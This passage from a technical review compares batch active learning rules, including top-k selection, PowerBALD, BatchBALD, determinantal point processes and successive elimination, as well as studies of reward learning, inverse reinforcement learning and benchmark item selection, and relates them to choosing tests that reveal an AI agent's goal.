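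The earlier tests T1 and T2, which split the four hypotheses differently, show the effect. Suppose a pool of 100 tests contains 20 versions of T1, 20 of T2 and 60 tests that give no information, and the evaluator needs a batch of ten. Top-k selection takes ten versions of T1 and gets 1.00 bits. Uniformly random choice gets 1.44 bits on average, even though most of its tests give no information. Power sampling with β = 1 gets about 1.9 bits, and greedy joint selection gets 1.96. The methods rank in the same order as on Repeated MNIST, with top-k selection below random choice.

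However, power sampling does not check whether two tests are near-duplicates, so its success depends on the pool. If the pool held 98 versions of T1 and only two of T2, a batch of ten drawn with β = 1 would include a version of T2 about 15% of the time. Uniformly random choice would include one 19% of the time, and greedy joint selection would always pick one as its second test. The method's success also depends on β. With β = 8, a version of T1 is about 11 times as likely to be drawn as a version of T2, and in the first pool 31% of batches would contain no version of T2.

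Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues give another reason for randomness: scores quickly go out of date. They trained a network on MNIST one label at a time and compared the initial ranking of images with later ones. After roughly 50 labels, the ranking of the images initially in the top 1% had partly reversed, because the network had learned from similar images. Top-k selection assumes that the ranking stays the same for the whole batch.

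They compared their rules with BatchBALD and with BADGE, which estimates how each example would change the network and uses clustering to pick examples that would change it in different ways. On MNIST with four repetitions of each image, power sampling with β = 1 almost matched BatchBALD, and with β = 8 it did better. It also beat BADGE. BatchBALD had an advantage in this comparison because it used batches of 5, while power sampling used batches of 10 and so retrained the network half as often.

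In a more realistic test, the pool came from 500,000 traffic-camera images of vehicles, many of them duplicates or uninformative. In batches of 100, PowerBALD did about as well as BADGE, and both were slightly ahead of top-k selection, but this experiment had only three trials. In another experiment, the task was to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between children, using partly simulated data from an infant health program. Over 400 trials, power sampling in batches of 10 clearly beat both top-k selection and random choice.

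Sampling was as fast as top-k selection, choosing 500 images from 10,000 in 0.2 seconds. BADGE took nearly seven minutes to do the same, and BatchBALD took more than eight hours. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues concluded that there is no reason to keep using top-k selection.

This comparison probably understates how well selection by exact joint information can work. Kirsch and Gal point out that BatchBALD's estimates get worse as the batch grows, until the last images are picked essentially at random. Sampling may therefore have done well partly because BatchBALD's estimates were poor. With a short list of goal hypotheses and exact calculations, greedy joint selection may do better against sampling than BatchBALD did.

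Top-k selection also did less harm later in training. In one experiment, Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues stopped updating the scores and kept choosing images from the old ranking. When they froze the scores after 20 labels, accuracy kept up with one-at-a-time selection for about 20 more labels and then fell behind. When they froze them after 120 labels, the next 50 choices did as well as choosing one at a time. They suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size as the network improves.

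### Approximations that subtract pairwise overlap

The approximations to BatchBALD that subtract pairwise overlap were also much faster. Kirsch tested 2-BALD only on MNIST, where it did about as well as BatchBALD in batches of 10 but did badly in larger ones.

Rubashevskii and colleagues tested the same approximation, under the name Large BatchBALD, on a wider range of data with five runs each. On MNIST, Large BatchBALD was slightly better than top-k selection and close to BatchBALD. With four noisy copies of each digit, it was much better than top-k selection, although slightly worse than random choice for the first few hundred labels. On photographs of house numbers, in batches of 50, top-k selection was worse than random choice until about 2,000 labels, while Large BatchBALD beat both from the start. Its advantage over top-k selection was small for repeated photographs in 10 classes and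 much clearer for those in 100 classes.

Power sampling with the Large BatchBALD scores was the best method, or close to it, on nearly every dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, this combination was significantly better than PowerBALD. On AG News, a collection of news articles, it was the most accurate method even in batches of 10, and both Large BatchBALD and PowerBALD beat BatchBALD. These results suggest that the randomness of power sampling and Large BatchBALD's explicit penalty for overlap both help. The penalty discourages known duplicates, and the randomness limits the damage when the penalty is inaccurate.

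### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) used power sampling to fill batches of 10 or 100 for every dataset, because it scales well and had performed comparably to more sophisticated methods. It used β values of 4 and 8 instead of the default of 1.

The most useful recent comparison is by Hu and Mussmann, who tested selection rules on 11 datasets. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from large pretrained models, so they could represent uncertainty about the weights more faithfully than with dropout. Each run started with 100 labels and added ten batches of ten. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over ten runs, for the six image and text datasets. In each of these, the classifier had to tell one class from all the others.

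| Data | Random choice | Top-k selection | BatchBALD | PowerBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | 80.9% | 79.6% | 82.6% | 81.2% |
| News articles | 80.6% | 77.0% | 78.7% | 81.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 75.4% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 82.8% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 82.2% |
| Wildlife photographs | 78.3% | 74.4% | 76.9% | 79.5% |
| Satellite images | 84.7% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 84.3% |
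| Average | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% |

BatchBALD beat top-k selection on all six datasets, by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, which confirms the original result. But random choice beat BatchBALD on five of them, and PowerBALD beat it on four. Many of these gaps are within the margin of error, which is mostly between one and three points but reaches five for the wildlife photographs. The gap between BatchBALD and random choice on the Yelp reviews is larger than the margin of error. On the other five datasets, which were tables of measurements, all four rules scored within two points of one another.

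The choice of score mattered more than the method of filling the batch. Hu and Mussmann also used a score called EPIG, which measures how much a label would reveal about the classifier's predictions on new examples rather than about its weights. Top-k selection with EPIG averaged 82.5% on the same six datasets, 5.6 points higher than top-k selection with information about the weights. Their own method, which uses imagined labels to help fill a batch, raised the average to 84.3%. Across all 11 datasets and three labeling budgets, its final accuracy was 1.5 points higher than that of top-k selection with EPIG (95% interval 0.5 to 2.6).

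Hu and Mussmann's results also contradict the claim that sampling is never worse than top-k selection. With EPIG scores, power sampling averaged 80.1% on the six datasets, 2.4 points below top-k selection. Of the three sampling rules, only the one based on ranks did about as well as top-k selection. Hu and Mussmann argue that the right amount of randomness depends on how much the highest-scoring examples overlap, which varies between datasets. The default of β = 1 was therefore a poor choice for some datasets, and someone paying for labels can't collect them several times to find a better value.

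Choosing the examples whose predicted label was least certain, a rule with no protection against redundancy, averaged 85.0% on the six datasets, slightly better than Hu and Mussmann's method. Their method was more consistent over all datasets and budgets. It was best or statistically tied for best in 88% of comparisons with rules of this simpler kind, compared with 71% for least-certain selection.

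The finding that moderate batches lose little has held up better. In Hu and Mussmann's experiment, their method in batches of 20 mostly performed as well as using the same score to choose 200 labels one at a time. *Diversity-Aware Batch-Mode Active Learning for Efficient Sampling in Data-Driven Constitutive Modeling* (2026), which chooses directions in which to load a simulated material, found that batches of two, three and four performed almost the same as choosing one at a time. It averaged only three runs, and it tested no batches larger than four because keeping every test both informative and different from the others becomes harder as a batch grows.

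Results from small batches may not hold for very large ones. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) ran about 4.6 million combinations of 92 datasets, 28 selection rules, six batch sizes and other settings. The rankings of the best rules were mostly similar across small batch sizes but quite different at very large ones. They also describe many contradictions in the literature, where several surveys recommend different rules and some found no rule that reliably beats random choice. A ranking from two or three datasets is therefore weak evidence about a new dataset.

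### A rule that rejects every repeat

*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (Ober, Diethe and colleagues, 2025) criticized BatchBALD for a different reason. In a small example with two classes, the pair with the highest joint information was the same point twice, because labels near that point were noisy. The paper instead scores a batch by the determinant of a covariance matrix, which records how the predicted probabilities for different examples vary together across hypotheses. For two tests with variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the determinant is v₁v₂ − c². It is large when both predictions vary a lot and independently, and zero when one prediction fully determines the other. Determinantal point processes, a family of probability models, use the same quantity to make sets of similar items unlikely.

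On CIFAR-10, the new rule was more accurate than BatchBALD for batches of 1, 10 and 50, and much faster for the larger batches. A batch of 1 can't contain redundancy, so the advantage at that size suggests that part of the improvement came from the different way of measuring uncertainty.

Rejecting repeats can be a mistake for an evaluator. T1 and T1′ have a determinant of 0.2025² − 0.2025² = 0, although the second test still adds information. T1 and T2 have a determinant of 0.2025 × 0.16 = 0.0324, so the rule correctly selects that pair. But with four hypotheses, the determinant is zero for every batch of more than three tests, because the predictions can vary in only three independent ways. Ober and colleagues note the same problem when a batch is at least as large as the number of sampled networks, and they adjust the covariance matrix to avoid it. An evaluator with a short list of hypotheses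 would need to make a similar adjustment or use joint information.

### From labels to rollouts

Preferring varied examples suits labeling because labels are nearly noiseless. Once a person has identified a digit as an 8, labeling a slightly altered copy adds almost no information. An agent's behavior can vary much more between similar tests, so avoiding repeats helps less than it does for digits.

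Top-k selection might do worse in agent testing than in these experiments, where the network is retrained after each batch. After a batch full of 8s, the retrained network usually gives 8s lower scores, so the next batch contains other digits. On MNIST, top-k selection had more than 20 rounds in which this correction could happen before it reached 95% accuracy. An evaluator who runs one large batch has no later rounds in which to correct for redundancy.

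Researchers also judge these experiments by accuracy, but a classifier can label 95% of images correctly and still often confuse two rare classes. If an evaluator's batch never separates two equally likely goals, the evaluator can only guess between them, as with T1 and T1′. Missing one distinction can therefore be a far greater loss to an evaluator than the 12–25% of labels in the BatchBALD experiments.

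BatchBALD's losses to random choice are weaker evidence against using joint information to test goals than against using it to choose data to label, because the two tasks have different aims. Labeling is meant to make a network more accurate, but BatchBALD scores information about the network's weights, which is only indirectly related to accuracy. Hu and Mussmann got much better results by scoring information about predictions instead. An evaluator wants to know which hypothesis is true, and joint information measures how much a batch of tests is expected to reveal about that.

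## Experiments on learning reward functions from batches of questions

Roboticists have run experiments on choosing batches of questions to learn what a person wants a robot to do. They represent the person's wishes as a reward function and use the answers to estimate it. An evaluator has much the same problem, except that the reward function belongs to the agent and the agent answers by acting. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) makes the most detailed comparison of rules for selecting batches for this task.

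### Questions about pairs of trajectories

A trajectory is a short stretch of robot behavior, such as a few seconds of driving. Each question shows a person two trajectories and asks which is better. In the model of Bıyık and colleagues, the reward of a trajectory ξ is wᵀφ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists features such as speed and distance to the nearest car, and w contains the unknown weights. If ψ is the difference between the features of trajectories A and B, the person prefers A with probability

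1 / (1 + e^(−wᵀψ)).

The answer is nearly certain when one trajectory is much better, and a coin flip when the two are equally good.

Each possible weight vector w is a goal hypothesis, because it gives a probability for every answer to every question. There are infinitely many, so the method draws 1,000 of them from the current probability distribution over w and calculates information scores as averages over this sample. Each batch has ten questions.

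The method chooses from 500,000 candidate questions about trajectories that the robot produced by acting at random. Comparing every possible batch is impractical, so the method shortlists the 200 questions with the highest information scores and picks the batch from those.

This shortlist is itself a top-k selection, with k = 200. If the pool contained 250 versions of T1, the best individual test in the four-hypothesis example, the shortlist would contain only those versions, and no rule could build a varied batch from it. An evaluator with few hypotheses can score the whole pool jointly and doesn't need a shortlist.

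### Top-k, medoids and elimination

Top-k selection, which Bıyık and colleagues call greedy, takes the ten questions with the highest scores. In *APReL*, which describes their software library for this kind of learning, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) warn that such a batch consists of nearly identical questions.

The medoid rule groups the shortlisted questions into ten clusters by the distance between their ψ vectors. From each cluster it takes the medoid, the question with the smallest average distance to the others. It uses the medoid rather than the more familiar mean because there may be no pair of trajectories with exactly the mean's features. The rule doesn't use information scores after the shortlist is made, so it may pass over the most informative question in a cluster.

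The boundary medoid rule spreads the questions out more. It keeps only the questions whose ψ vectors lie on the boundary of the shortlist's convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the ψ vectors. It then groups these questions into ten clusters and takes the medoid of each.

Successive elimination finds the two closest questions on the shortlist, drops the one with the lower information score, and repeats this until ten remain. It uses the scores at every step, but only to choose between those two questions.

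All three rules use the distance between ψ vectors to measure redundancy. This is reasonable because two questions with the same ψ have the same answer probabilities under every possible w, however different their trajectories look. But the measure misses duplicates that differ only in the order of their two trajectories. Swapping the trajectories changes ψ to −ψ, which can be far from ψ, without changing the information the question provides.

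### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of similar items unlikely. Each question i has a score qᵢ, here its information score, and each pair of questions has a similarity Sᵢⱼ between 0 and 1. These form a matrix with entries

Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ,

and the probability of a batch A is proportional to det L_A, the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to the batch. For two questions with similarity s, this is

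q₁²q₂² − (q₁ s q₂)² = q₁²q₂²(1 − s²).

The determinant rises with both scores and falls to zero as the questions become identical. Each question can be pictured as an arrow of length qᵢ, with similar questions pointing in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the arrows span, so it is largest when the arrows are long and at right angles to each other.

Bıyık, Anari and colleagues developed the method earlier, mainly for classification, in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019). The similarity of two questions is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their ψ vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. An exponent γ on the scores adjusts the balance between information and diversity. The 2024 experiments used γ = 1.

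Drawing a batch at random from this distribution would sometimes produce a poor one, so Bıyık and colleagues look for the distribution's mode, the batch with the largest determinant. Finding the mode exactly is NP-hard, so they approximate it by starting with the highest-scoring question and repeatedly adding whichever question increases the determinant most. Each added question multiplies the determinant by q² times the share of the question's squared length that lies outside the directions already covered by the batch.

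The guarantee for this procedure is weak, because the determinant it finds can be smaller than the largest one by a factor that grows roughly like a power of kᵏ, where k is the batch size. No efficient method can avoid a loss that grows exponentially with k. The 2019 paper gives a slower method that comes within a factor of eᵏ, or about 22,000 for a batch of ten. These factors apply to the determinant, so they aren't directly comparable with the 63% guarantee, which applies to joint information measured in bits.

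### How the DPP depends on its similarity measure

The four-hypothesis example shows what happens when the similarity measure is wrong. The near-duplicates T1 and T1′ each score 0.714 bits, and T2, which tests a different distinction, scores 0.531 bits. Suppose T2 has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others, and the evaluator measures similarity by comparing the scenarios' wording.

| Similarity of T1 and T1′ | Determinant for T1 and T1′ | Determinant for T1 and T2 | Pair selected | Joint information |
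|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.142 | T1 and T2 | 1.245 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.194 | 0.142 | T1 and T1′ | 0.880 bits |

With a similarity of 0.95, the DPP selects the better pair. If rewording T1′ lowers the similarity to 0.5, the DPP selects the duplicates, even though the tests still reveal the same information. The switch happens at a similarity of about 0.67.

Sampling from the DPP instead of taking its mode would reduce the error but not remove it. The redundant pair would come up 8% of the time at a similarity of 0.95 and 41% of the time at 0.5, compared with 33% when choosing two of the three tests uniformly at random.

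The DPP can also pass over a useful test because its wording is similar to another test's. If T2 were a lightly edited version of T1, like the harmless version of a whistleblowing scenario, their similarity might be 0.95. Their determinant would then be only 0.014, and the DPP would choose T1 and T1′ instead unless the similarity of those two was above about 0.97.

Successive elimination handles the reworded T1′ better. At a similarity of 0.5, T1 and T1′ are still the closest pair, so the rule drops one of them and keeps T2. Elimination only requires the similarities to be in the right order, while the DPP also requires their sizes to be right relative to the scores. But if the rewording lowered the similarity of T1 and T1′ below 0.1, elimination would drop T2 and keep the duplicates.

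An evaluator could compare tests by their rows in the prediction table instead of their surface features. But a repeat has the same row as the original, so the DPP would never select both. The determinant rule of Ober and colleagues has the same problem.

A determinant can value repeats correctly if it includes the noise. When outcomes are normally distributed, as in the earlier model of detour lengths, the joint information of a batch is exactly

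½ log₂ det(I + K/σ²),

where K holds the covariances between the tests' noise-free outcomes, σ² is now the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. For one test run twice, with both variances equal to 1, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and the joint information is 0.79 bits. This matches the 0.5 and 0.29 bits that the two runs add. Without the identity matrix the determinant would be zero. For tests with a few discrete outcomes, an evaluator who has the prediction table can calculate joint information directly and has little reason to use a DPP.

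### Which rules learned fastest

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on five simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to an object (Fetch), driving near another car (Driver), tossing an object at baskets (Tosser), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and swimming (Swimmer). For each task they drew 100 random weight vectors and simulated a person with those weights who always gave the correct answer. Each run used 60 questions in batches of ten, or 90 for Lunar Lander, which has the most features.

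They measured success by the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They compared the rules by the area under their learning curves, which reflects both how early a rule learned and how close it ended to the truth. Besides the rules above, they tested simulated annealing, a general search method, to search directly for the batch with the highest joint information. They limited its search time to what the slowest of the other rules needed.

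| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| DPP and all other rules | DPP better on four tasks (p < 0.005); successive elimination best on Lunar Lander |
| Successive elimination and annealing | Elimination better on four tasks (p < 0.005); similar on Driver |
| Successive elimination and boundary medoids | Elimination better on all five (p < 0.05 on Swimmer, p < 0.005 elsewhere) |
| Annealing and boundary medoids | Annealing better on four tasks (p < 0.05 on Fetch, p < 0.005 on three); boundary medoids better on Swimmer (p < 0.05) |
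| Boundary medoids and medoids | Boundary medoids better on all five (p < 0.005) |
| Medoids and top-k | Medoids better on four tasks (p < 0.005); similar on Lunar Lander |

Top-k selection came last overall. This is good evidence that redundancy is a problem when the unknown is a reward function, because the result held on tasks with different robots and features. But p-values from 100 matched runs show that the differences are consistent, not how large they are, and the study doesn't estimate how many questions those differences would save.

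Bıyık and colleagues don't explain the Lunar Lander exception. One possible cause is a poor value for the DPP's σ, which they set by a rule of thumb based on the number of features and the batch size. Successive elimination has no such setting.

Annealing had little time to search an enormous number of batches, so the DPP's better results don't show that a determinant is a better criterion than joint information. The study didn't include greedy joint selection, which would have been a stronger competitor. An ordinary computer could build a batch this way in about a second with 200 candidates and 1,000 sampled weight vectors.

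The simulated people also answered without noise, although the learning method allowed for it, so repeating a question was never useful. This made the task easier for rules that favor variety, and their advantage could be smaller with an agent whose behavior varies between rollouts.

### Speed, and a comparison that changes two things

Choosing questions in batches took 2.85 to 3.70 seconds per question. Within any one task, the fastest and slowest batch rules differed by less than half a second, so avoiding redundancy added almost no time. The non-batch method, which optimized each question after the previous answer, took 36 seconds per question on Driver, 46 on Tosser, 69 on Lunar Lander and 146 on Swimmer, and was too slow to use on Fetch. Four minutes is enough time for about 80 questions at three seconds each, but for only one to six with the non-batch method on the other four tasks.

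These figures don't isolate the effect of batching, because the batch and non-batch methods searched different spaces. The batch rules chose from the 500,000 prepared questions. The non-batch method searched the continuous space of starting positions and robot actions for the best question, and on Tosser and Lunar Lander this search did badly enough to hurt learning. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that a non-batch method choosing from the prepared questions would learn more per question than the DPP. They left it out because rescoring the whole pool after every answer would be too slow.

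Their runs on Driver with different batch sizes give a cleaner comparison, because all of them used the same method and pool. As expected, they found that larger batches take less time per question but need more questions. They suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size, since the earliest questions are the most informative. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues gave the same advice for labeling images.

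The time savings matter little to an evaluator with a dozen goal hypotheses, because running the rollouts takes much longer than choosing the tests.

### Ten people and noisy answers

Bıyık and colleagues also recruited ten people, who each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing. About 70 questions were enough to produce sensible driving, and about 100 to learn how a person wanted the object tossed. The learned weights showed that some people wanted the object in the near basket and others in the far one, and that two people tolerated collisions more than the rest.

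This study shows that batches of questions can recover people's goals from imperfect answers, but it doesn't help in choosing between the rules because everyone got questions picked by successive elimination. The scores came from volume removal, an older criterion that favors questions whose possible answers are equally likely. According to *APReL*, volume removal often pairs very similar trajectories. A person can only guess between them, so the criterion has the same weakness as maximum entropy sampling.

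### Preferences between chatbot replies

Developers of language models ask people similar questions to train reward models, which predict which of two replies a person will prefer. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compared ways of choosing these questions in batches of 50, using a public collection of preferences from Anthropic and averaging results over 50 runs. One method, D-optimal design, maximizes the determinant of a matrix that measures information about the model's parameters. When outcomes are normally distributed, this also maximizes joint information.

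D-optimal design did well early on but then had trouble improving. The paper attributes this to the design ignoring the answers as they came in. Uncertainty sampling, which used the answers, started more slowly but ended about level with the paper's own method, which was the best overall. An evaluator might therefore lose little by fixing the first batch in advance, provided later batches are chosen using its results.

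*Reviving The Classics* (2025), which compares scoring rules for the same kind of question, notes that BALD and BatchBALD need a Bayesian model, which ordinary reward models don't provide. An evaluator who has written down goal hypotheses and prior probabilities already has such a model.

### Choosing environments to reveal an agent's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behavior instead of from answers to questions. Some researchers let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the agent, which is very close to choosing tests of the agent's goal.

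Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why behavior may not reveal a reward function. Some reward functions, such as one that is double another, lead to the same behavior in every environment, so the difference between them doesn't matter. Others lead to the same behavior only in the environments tried so far. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also value square y and pass through it when convenient. Moving the walls distinguishes the two hypotheses, because an agent that values y will settle for it when x is far enough away.

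An experimenter who can build any environment can put many tests in a single one. Amin and Singh pair up the states and let the agent either stay or move to the partner state. Its choices show which state of each pair it prefers, so an environment with 100 states makes 50 comparisons at once. The number of environments needed to find the best and worst states this way, and then measure the others against them, grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

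*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a similar construction in which the experimenter adds a known reward to each state and sees whether the agent still leaves it. This runs a binary search for every state in parallel. Seven environments chosen in sequence are enough to find each state's reward to within 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. An experimenter who fixes them all in advance would need 99, because each environment compares a state's reward with only one threshold. Packing many tests into an environment therefore doesn't remove the adaptivity gap.

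Both constructions also require the experimenter to know what the agent would do in every state. A rollout shows what the agent does only in the states it visits, so a real evaluator would need many rollouts from different starting points.

### Chosen environments against random ones

Amin and Singh also ran a more realistic experiment, in which the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Each round, their method sampled ten mazes and used the one expected to rule out the most reward functions in the worst case. After 25 rounds, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of drawing mazes at random. Their method reached 0.97 after 16 rounds.

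An evaluator could have run all the random mazes in a single batch, so the gap is some evidence of what an evaluator loses by fixing the tests in advance. But the gap also includes the loss from choosing mazes at random, and a well-designed batch of 25 mazes would probably do better.

In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) choose the environment where the best policy under current beliefs is expected to fall furthest short of what the agent would achieve. Unlike the information score, this criterion ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect which actions are best. In a small maze with three goal squares, watching the agent in three layouts chosen this way revealed all the goals, while watching it repeatedly in one fixed layout revealed only the nearest. Random layouts also failed to reveal all three, and some gave no information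 because they had no path to any goal.

The advantage was less consistent in larger tasks. Each method learned a reward function from 50 expert trajectories. The researchers then trained a new agent on each learned function and tested it in unfamiliar environments. In the table, 100 is expert performance, 0 is the performance of a random policy, and the margins are standard errors.

| Task | Environments chosen in turn | Random environments | One environment |
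|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Random environments did about as well as carefully chosen ones on Hopper and HalfCheetah, two simulated walking robots, so using several environments mattered more than how they were chosen. Each environment supplied five or ten trajectories, and Kleine Buening and colleagues found that several trajectories per environment made the inference more stable. Repeating tests in several environments therefore worked better than repeating one test 50 times.

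### One environment or question per round

Neither these methods nor more recent ones choose several environments together for their joint information. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one starting state at a time, choosing the one expected to give the most information about the reward. In its example, the penalties for mud, water and lava are unknown, and the method requests a demonstration from the corner where the expert's route would reveal the most.

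*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also selects one environment per round, but its criterion would be easy to adapt to choosing batches. The criterion compares the information a new environment would add with a running total for the environments already used. Test results affect this calculation only by updating the estimate of the reward function. An evaluator could therefore hold that estimate fixed and add each selected environment to the total before choosing the next, until the batch was full. This would avoid redundancy, but the quality of the batch would depend on the accuracy of the initial estimate.

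*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to selecting items jointly. Its method shows a designer several candidate reward functions, with the behavior each one produces, and asks which is best. It chooses one question at a time by its information score, but it also has to choose the options within each question. Two options that produce the same behavior are redundant, like two near-duplicate tests. The method builds each question by repeatedly adding the option that raises the question's score most. With five options from a pool of 100, this worked as well as taking the best of 10,000 random questions, and much better than a random question.

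*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends the method to batches of environments that the agent has encountered, rather than batches of questions. Liampas chooses one question for its total information across the batch, and the designer answers it separately for each environment. This could suit an evaluator who has a fixed set of environments and can vary only the questions.

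### Test sets fixed in advance

Researchers choose whole sets of tests at once for the simpler problem of checking whether an agent has one particular reward function. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a driver's test that works for any agent. The paper assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, so every choice between a good and a bad option gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. An agent passes if its weights satisfy all of these inequalities.

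Many of these inequalities follow from others. An agent that gives positive weight to both safety and speed must also give positive weight to their sum, so a third question about the sum is unnecessary if the agent passes the other two. Comparing the questions in pairs would not reveal this, because the third question is not a duplicate of either. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and remove such questions. In a simulated driving task, one test with perfect accuracy needed only six of the original 100 questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences was less accurate, at 72%.

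They also tried a rule, similar to top-k selection, that tests the agent in every state where the choice of action matters more than a set threshold. This rule used many more questions than the other methods in random grid worlds, because different states often matter for the same reason. A better rule came from *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a method for choosing the demonstrations that best teach a known reward function. It repeatedly adds the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities. This is another submodular problem, so the 63% guarantee applies to the number of inequalities covered.

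Verification needs fewer tests than identifying a goal because it doesn't have to distinguish the wrong goals from one another. If an agent fails, its actual goal may therefore remain unknown. Removing every redundant question leaves no protection against noise. If each of six questions has a 5% chance of a misleading answer, an agent with the right goal fails at least one of them 26% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 4%.

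## Studies of choosing benchmark items for language models

Running a large benchmark on a new language model is expensive, so researchers have looked for small subsets of items that give nearly the same result. In most of their experiments, as in the labeling experiments, they start with recorded results, hide most of the answers, and check how few items a selection rule would have needed. These studies estimate a model's score or rank, not its goal.

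Good items for estimating an average score are typical of many others, so choosing them can leave out good tests of an agent's goal, which may be unlike anything else in the pool. Suppose two goals lead to the same behavior in 990 of 1,000 scenarios and to different behavior in the other ten. Only those ten help an evaluator identify the goal, but someone estimating the average score can ignore them, because together they can change it by at most one percentage point.

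### Predicting a score from earlier models' answers

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed of these methods. It uses the results of earlier "reference" models to decide which items to run on a new one. It puts two items in the same bucket if every reference model scored the same on both. It then assumes the new model has an unknown ability on each bucket, and its initial estimate of that ability is the reference models' average score on the bucket.

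Abilities for different buckets are correlated. If items are scored right or wrong, the correlation between two buckets is

e^(−βd),

where d is the share of reference models that got one right and the other wrong, and β is a number the method fits to the new model's results. With β = 1, the correlation is 0.90 if a tenth of the reference models differed on the two items and 0.61 if half of them did. Each result therefore also changes the forecast for items the new model hasn't answered.

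The next item is the one expected to give the most information about the overall score. In this model, where all the uncertainties are Gaussian, that information is

½ log₂(V / V′),

where V is the variance of the overall score before the item and V′ is the variance after it. An item that lowers the variance by 10% gives 0.076 bits. The method stops when its estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than a limit set by the user.

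The method accounts for redundancy when choosing two items together. If the items are equally informative and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the pair removes 2/(1 + ρ) times as much variance as either item alone. This factor falls from 2 when the scores are uncorrelated to 1 when they are perfectly correlated, in which case the second item removes no additional variance.

### Gains over random choice

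Zhang, Dorner and Hardt argued in 2025 that choosing items non-randomly might not help. They also found it hard to beat the plain average of a random subset when the new model is much stronger than the reference models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested both points on seven benchmarks, with 200 runs of each method. In half of their comparisons, the new models were the ten best available, and the reference models ranked well below them.

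They also ran a version of BayesAME that picks items at random but still uses the records to estimate the score, so their results can show separately how much improvement comes from choosing items and how much comes from using the records. The table shows some of the results obtained with half of the available reference models. Each figure combines the errors at every subset size, giving more weight to larger subsets.

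| Benchmark | Random items, plain average | Random items, BayesAME estimate | Selected items, BayesAME estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions), right or wrong | 76.5 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions), right or wrong | 72.5 | 56.1 | 49.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (business and law), probabilities | 27.8 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| BBH (reasoning), probabilities | 35.2 | 17.5 | 13.0 |
| GPQA, probabilities, stronger new models | 56.6 | 40.8 | 40.4 |

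"Probabilities" means that the score is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which carries more information than whether it was right.

Across the 24 comparisons of this kind, BayesAME's error was 10–63% lower than that of a random subset with a plain average. Most of this reduction came from better estimation. With random items, using the records lowered the error by an average of 28%. Selecting the items lowered it by a further 12% on average (range 1–27%) in the 16 comparisons where the method selected them. If error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, as in simple random sampling, a 12% reduction is equivalent to needing about 23% fewer items for the same error.

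This convincingly answers the doubts about plain averages. The case for selection is weaker but still good, because selection helped about as much with the stronger new models as with the others, and evaluators often test new models that are better than those with recorded results.

Spreading out the chosen items did not work by itself. One rival method adds the item that best covers the remaining variety in the reference models' results, then weights each chosen item by the number of items closest to it. On right-or-wrong scores, its error was 8 to 28 times that of an unweighted average over a random subset. It beat this baseline in only one of the 24 comparisons. A likely reason is that the weighting makes a single right or wrong answer stand for a whole cluster of items.

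### Why BayesAME sometimes reverts to random choice

In the other eight comparisons, BayesAME picked items at random because too many of them had the same record of scores from the reference models. It does this whenever the items outnumber the different records by more than ten. For example, right-or-wrong scores from nine reference models allow only 512 different records, so many items in a benchmark of 1,000 must share a record. All the questions that every reference model answered correctly also share one record.

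All items in a bucket have the same expected information, so the method cannot rank them. But the new model may get only some of them right, for reasons that made no difference to the earlier models. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that the method's selection then biased the estimate, especially when one bucket was much larger than the rest. Random selection avoids this bias because, on average, it draws from each bucket in proportion to its size.

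An evaluator who relies on past behavior faces a similar problem. If every earlier agent moved right in two CoinRun levels, the records for those levels are the same. The levels could still distinguish between two possible goals of a new agent if one level ends in a solid wall and the other in a permeable one.

### Batches and looking ahead
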